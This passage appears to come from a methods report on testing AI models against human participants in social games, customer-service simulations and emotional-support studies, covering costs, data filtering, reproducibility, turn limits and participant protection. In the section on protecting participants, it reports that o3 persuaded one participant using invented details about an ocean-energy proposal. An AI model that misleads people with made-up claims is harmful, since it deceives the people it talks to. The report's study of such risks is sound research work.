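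Researchers also have to discard some of the games they pay for. Moore and colleagues recruited only people with at least 1,000 previous submissions on the recruitment platform and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. They still excluded games in which players wrote fewer than ten characters per message, spent under five seconds per turn or left early. In their 2026 follow-up, they kept only 146 of the 370 finished games in the experiment on people's own values. At that rate, researchers would need about 990 finished games to get 390 usable ones. At 20 minutes per game, that would take 330 hours and $4,950 in pay.

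For their customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of each session and kept those that scored at least 80 out of 100. They compared its decisions with one researcher's on 51 sessions. The researcher agreed with 34 of GPT-5's 36 acceptances and 9 of its 15 rejections. If those 51 sessions were typical, the team needed about 700 sessions to get its 495.

Such a filter may also bias the results. GPT-5 judged whether participants made a reasonable effort to play the customer, so it may have removed some of the careless or uncooperative behavior that distinguishes people from simulated users.

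Having each person play several games is cheaper but makes the results less independent. Some MindGames players won every game and others won none, so the 401 games by 124 people provide less evidence than 401 games by different people would. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by recruiting 451 people for their 495 sessions.

### Running the same test twice

People who have already taken a test are no longer new to it, so repeating it requires new participants. Moore and colleagues originally ran the hidden and revealed conditions at the same time, but in 2025 an error forced them to rerun the revealed condition with new people. Their published comparison of people's results in hidden and revealed games is therefore between groups that played at different times.

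Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. At the same level of difficulty, the agent's success rates differed between groups by about 8 points on average. Chance alone could produce differences of roughly that size, so a human baseline from one group of 165 sessions could easily shift by several points if the test were repeated.

They also replaced the agent, GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested it with five of the simulated users. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places in the ranking of simulators by likeness to people. This comparison still used the human conversations with GPT-5.2, because a new human baseline would have meant recruiting again. For GPT-3.5-turbo, one component of the index, the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulated customer and with people, fell from 34 points to 10.5. The size of a simulator's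 error can therefore depend on the agent it talks to.

AI partners change too, when a company updates or withdraws a model. Even the scripted target in MindGames relies on GPT-4o to recognise what each message discloses or asks, so an exact repeat requires the same version of GPT-4o. With another model, the target might reply differently to the same message. Recording the version is a simple precaution, but the 2025 paper gives two different dates, 2 and 20 November 2024, for the version of GPT-4o it tested as a persuader.

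Models with downloadable weights are easier to preserve, but episodes will still differ between runs because a small change in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Researchers can therefore expect to reproduce an average result but not a particular episode.

### Limits and software

Two tests with the same tasks can give different scores if they allow different numbers of messages. In the hidden condition of MindGames, people needed several messages to do well and had won only 20 percent of games by their third, while extra messages hardly helped the models. The models would have outscored people if the test had allowed only one message, and the human lead would have been smaller than the published one if it had allowed three.

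EnactToM gives teams twice as many turns and messages as the full-information run. This allows for the extra coordination, but the factor of two is a choice, and a tighter limit would probably lower the scores.

The software around the model can also affect the results. MindGames limited messages to 300 characters. People could not send anything longer, but the program cut off longer messages from the models. In one published game, two of o1-preview's messages end partway through a question, one of them with "Do you think choosi". The study attributes the models' failures to asking too few questions, and the cutoff may have removed some of the questions they did ask. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and people, because o1-preview also disclosed far more in its first message than people did in theirs.

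In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants could see some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, which made its replies seem long-winded to some. A cleaner display might have improved their ratings of how human the agent seemed. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless each comes with the partner's exact version, the turn and message limits, the prompts and the code that connects them.

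### What the savings give up

Generated tasks cost little to build, but when the generator learns from tasks that current models fail, as EnactToM's does, the scores can't be used to estimate how often models would fail on ordinary tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing tasks at random, though many of those tasks will then need no reasoning about other minds.

Frozen transcripts save even more. Li and colleagues got 2,880 probes from 160 negotiations without rerunning any of them. Every model can read the same evidence, so the comparison is fair and easy to repeat. But a model reading a transcript can't ask its own questions, so transcripts can't test that skill, which was o1-preview's main weakness in MindGames.

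A scripted partner lets a model ask questions and makes it clear which replies the model should get, but it is less realistic than a human partner. For example, o3's low score against the program in hidden games poorly predicted how it would do with people.

Zhou and colleagues compromise by having people repeat a subset of the simulated test, and the subset's size limits what it can confirm. With 50 separate human conversations per agent, researchers can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more, and with 100, gaps of about 20 or more. They can use a subset of this size to expose a badly misleading simulator, but not to confirm that one leading model is five points better than another.

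### Protecting participants

In the first MindGames study, people tried to persuade a program, so nobody was at risk of being misled about policy. The game also prevented persuaders from giving false information about the proposals. Participants did not learn what kind of partner they had until after their last game. Telling them earlier could have changed how they played, the usual reason for delaying such information.

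The risk is greater when a model tries to change people's real opinions. In the 2026 study, o3 persuaded one participant with invented details about an ocean-energy proposal. Even after learning that the persuader was an AI, that person would not know which details were false. Researchers running such tests should correct each invented claim, so they need to read the conversations before participants leave or soon after.

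Emotional-support tests raise a different problem, because participants may be in real distress. Gong and colleagues asked people to choose a topic that matched their own experience, and 49 of the 302 rankings were about ongoing depression. Participants read four or five replies in each of three rounds, so each person could see up to 15 replies, whereas an ordinary user would see three. The researchers limited the number of models per person to avoid tiring participants.

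Some of the replies came from versions of Llama whose training had lowered their ethics ratings in tests without human participants. On one of the two collections, it had also lowered their safety ratings. Researchers who run those tests first could drop such a version before anyone in distress reads its advice. An ethics board approved the study, and participants gave consent, were paid and could withdraw at any time. The paper's ethics statement does not mention screening people for a current crisis or offering them support afterwards.

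Participants may also prefer less cautious replies. Several disliked being urged to seek professional help or call a crisis line just because they had mentioned feeling down, and one called this "overkill". They may have been right that they didn't need help. But the top-ranked reply became part of the conversation, so someone who did need help could have ranked another reply above the one that suggested it, and the conversation would have continued without that suggestion.
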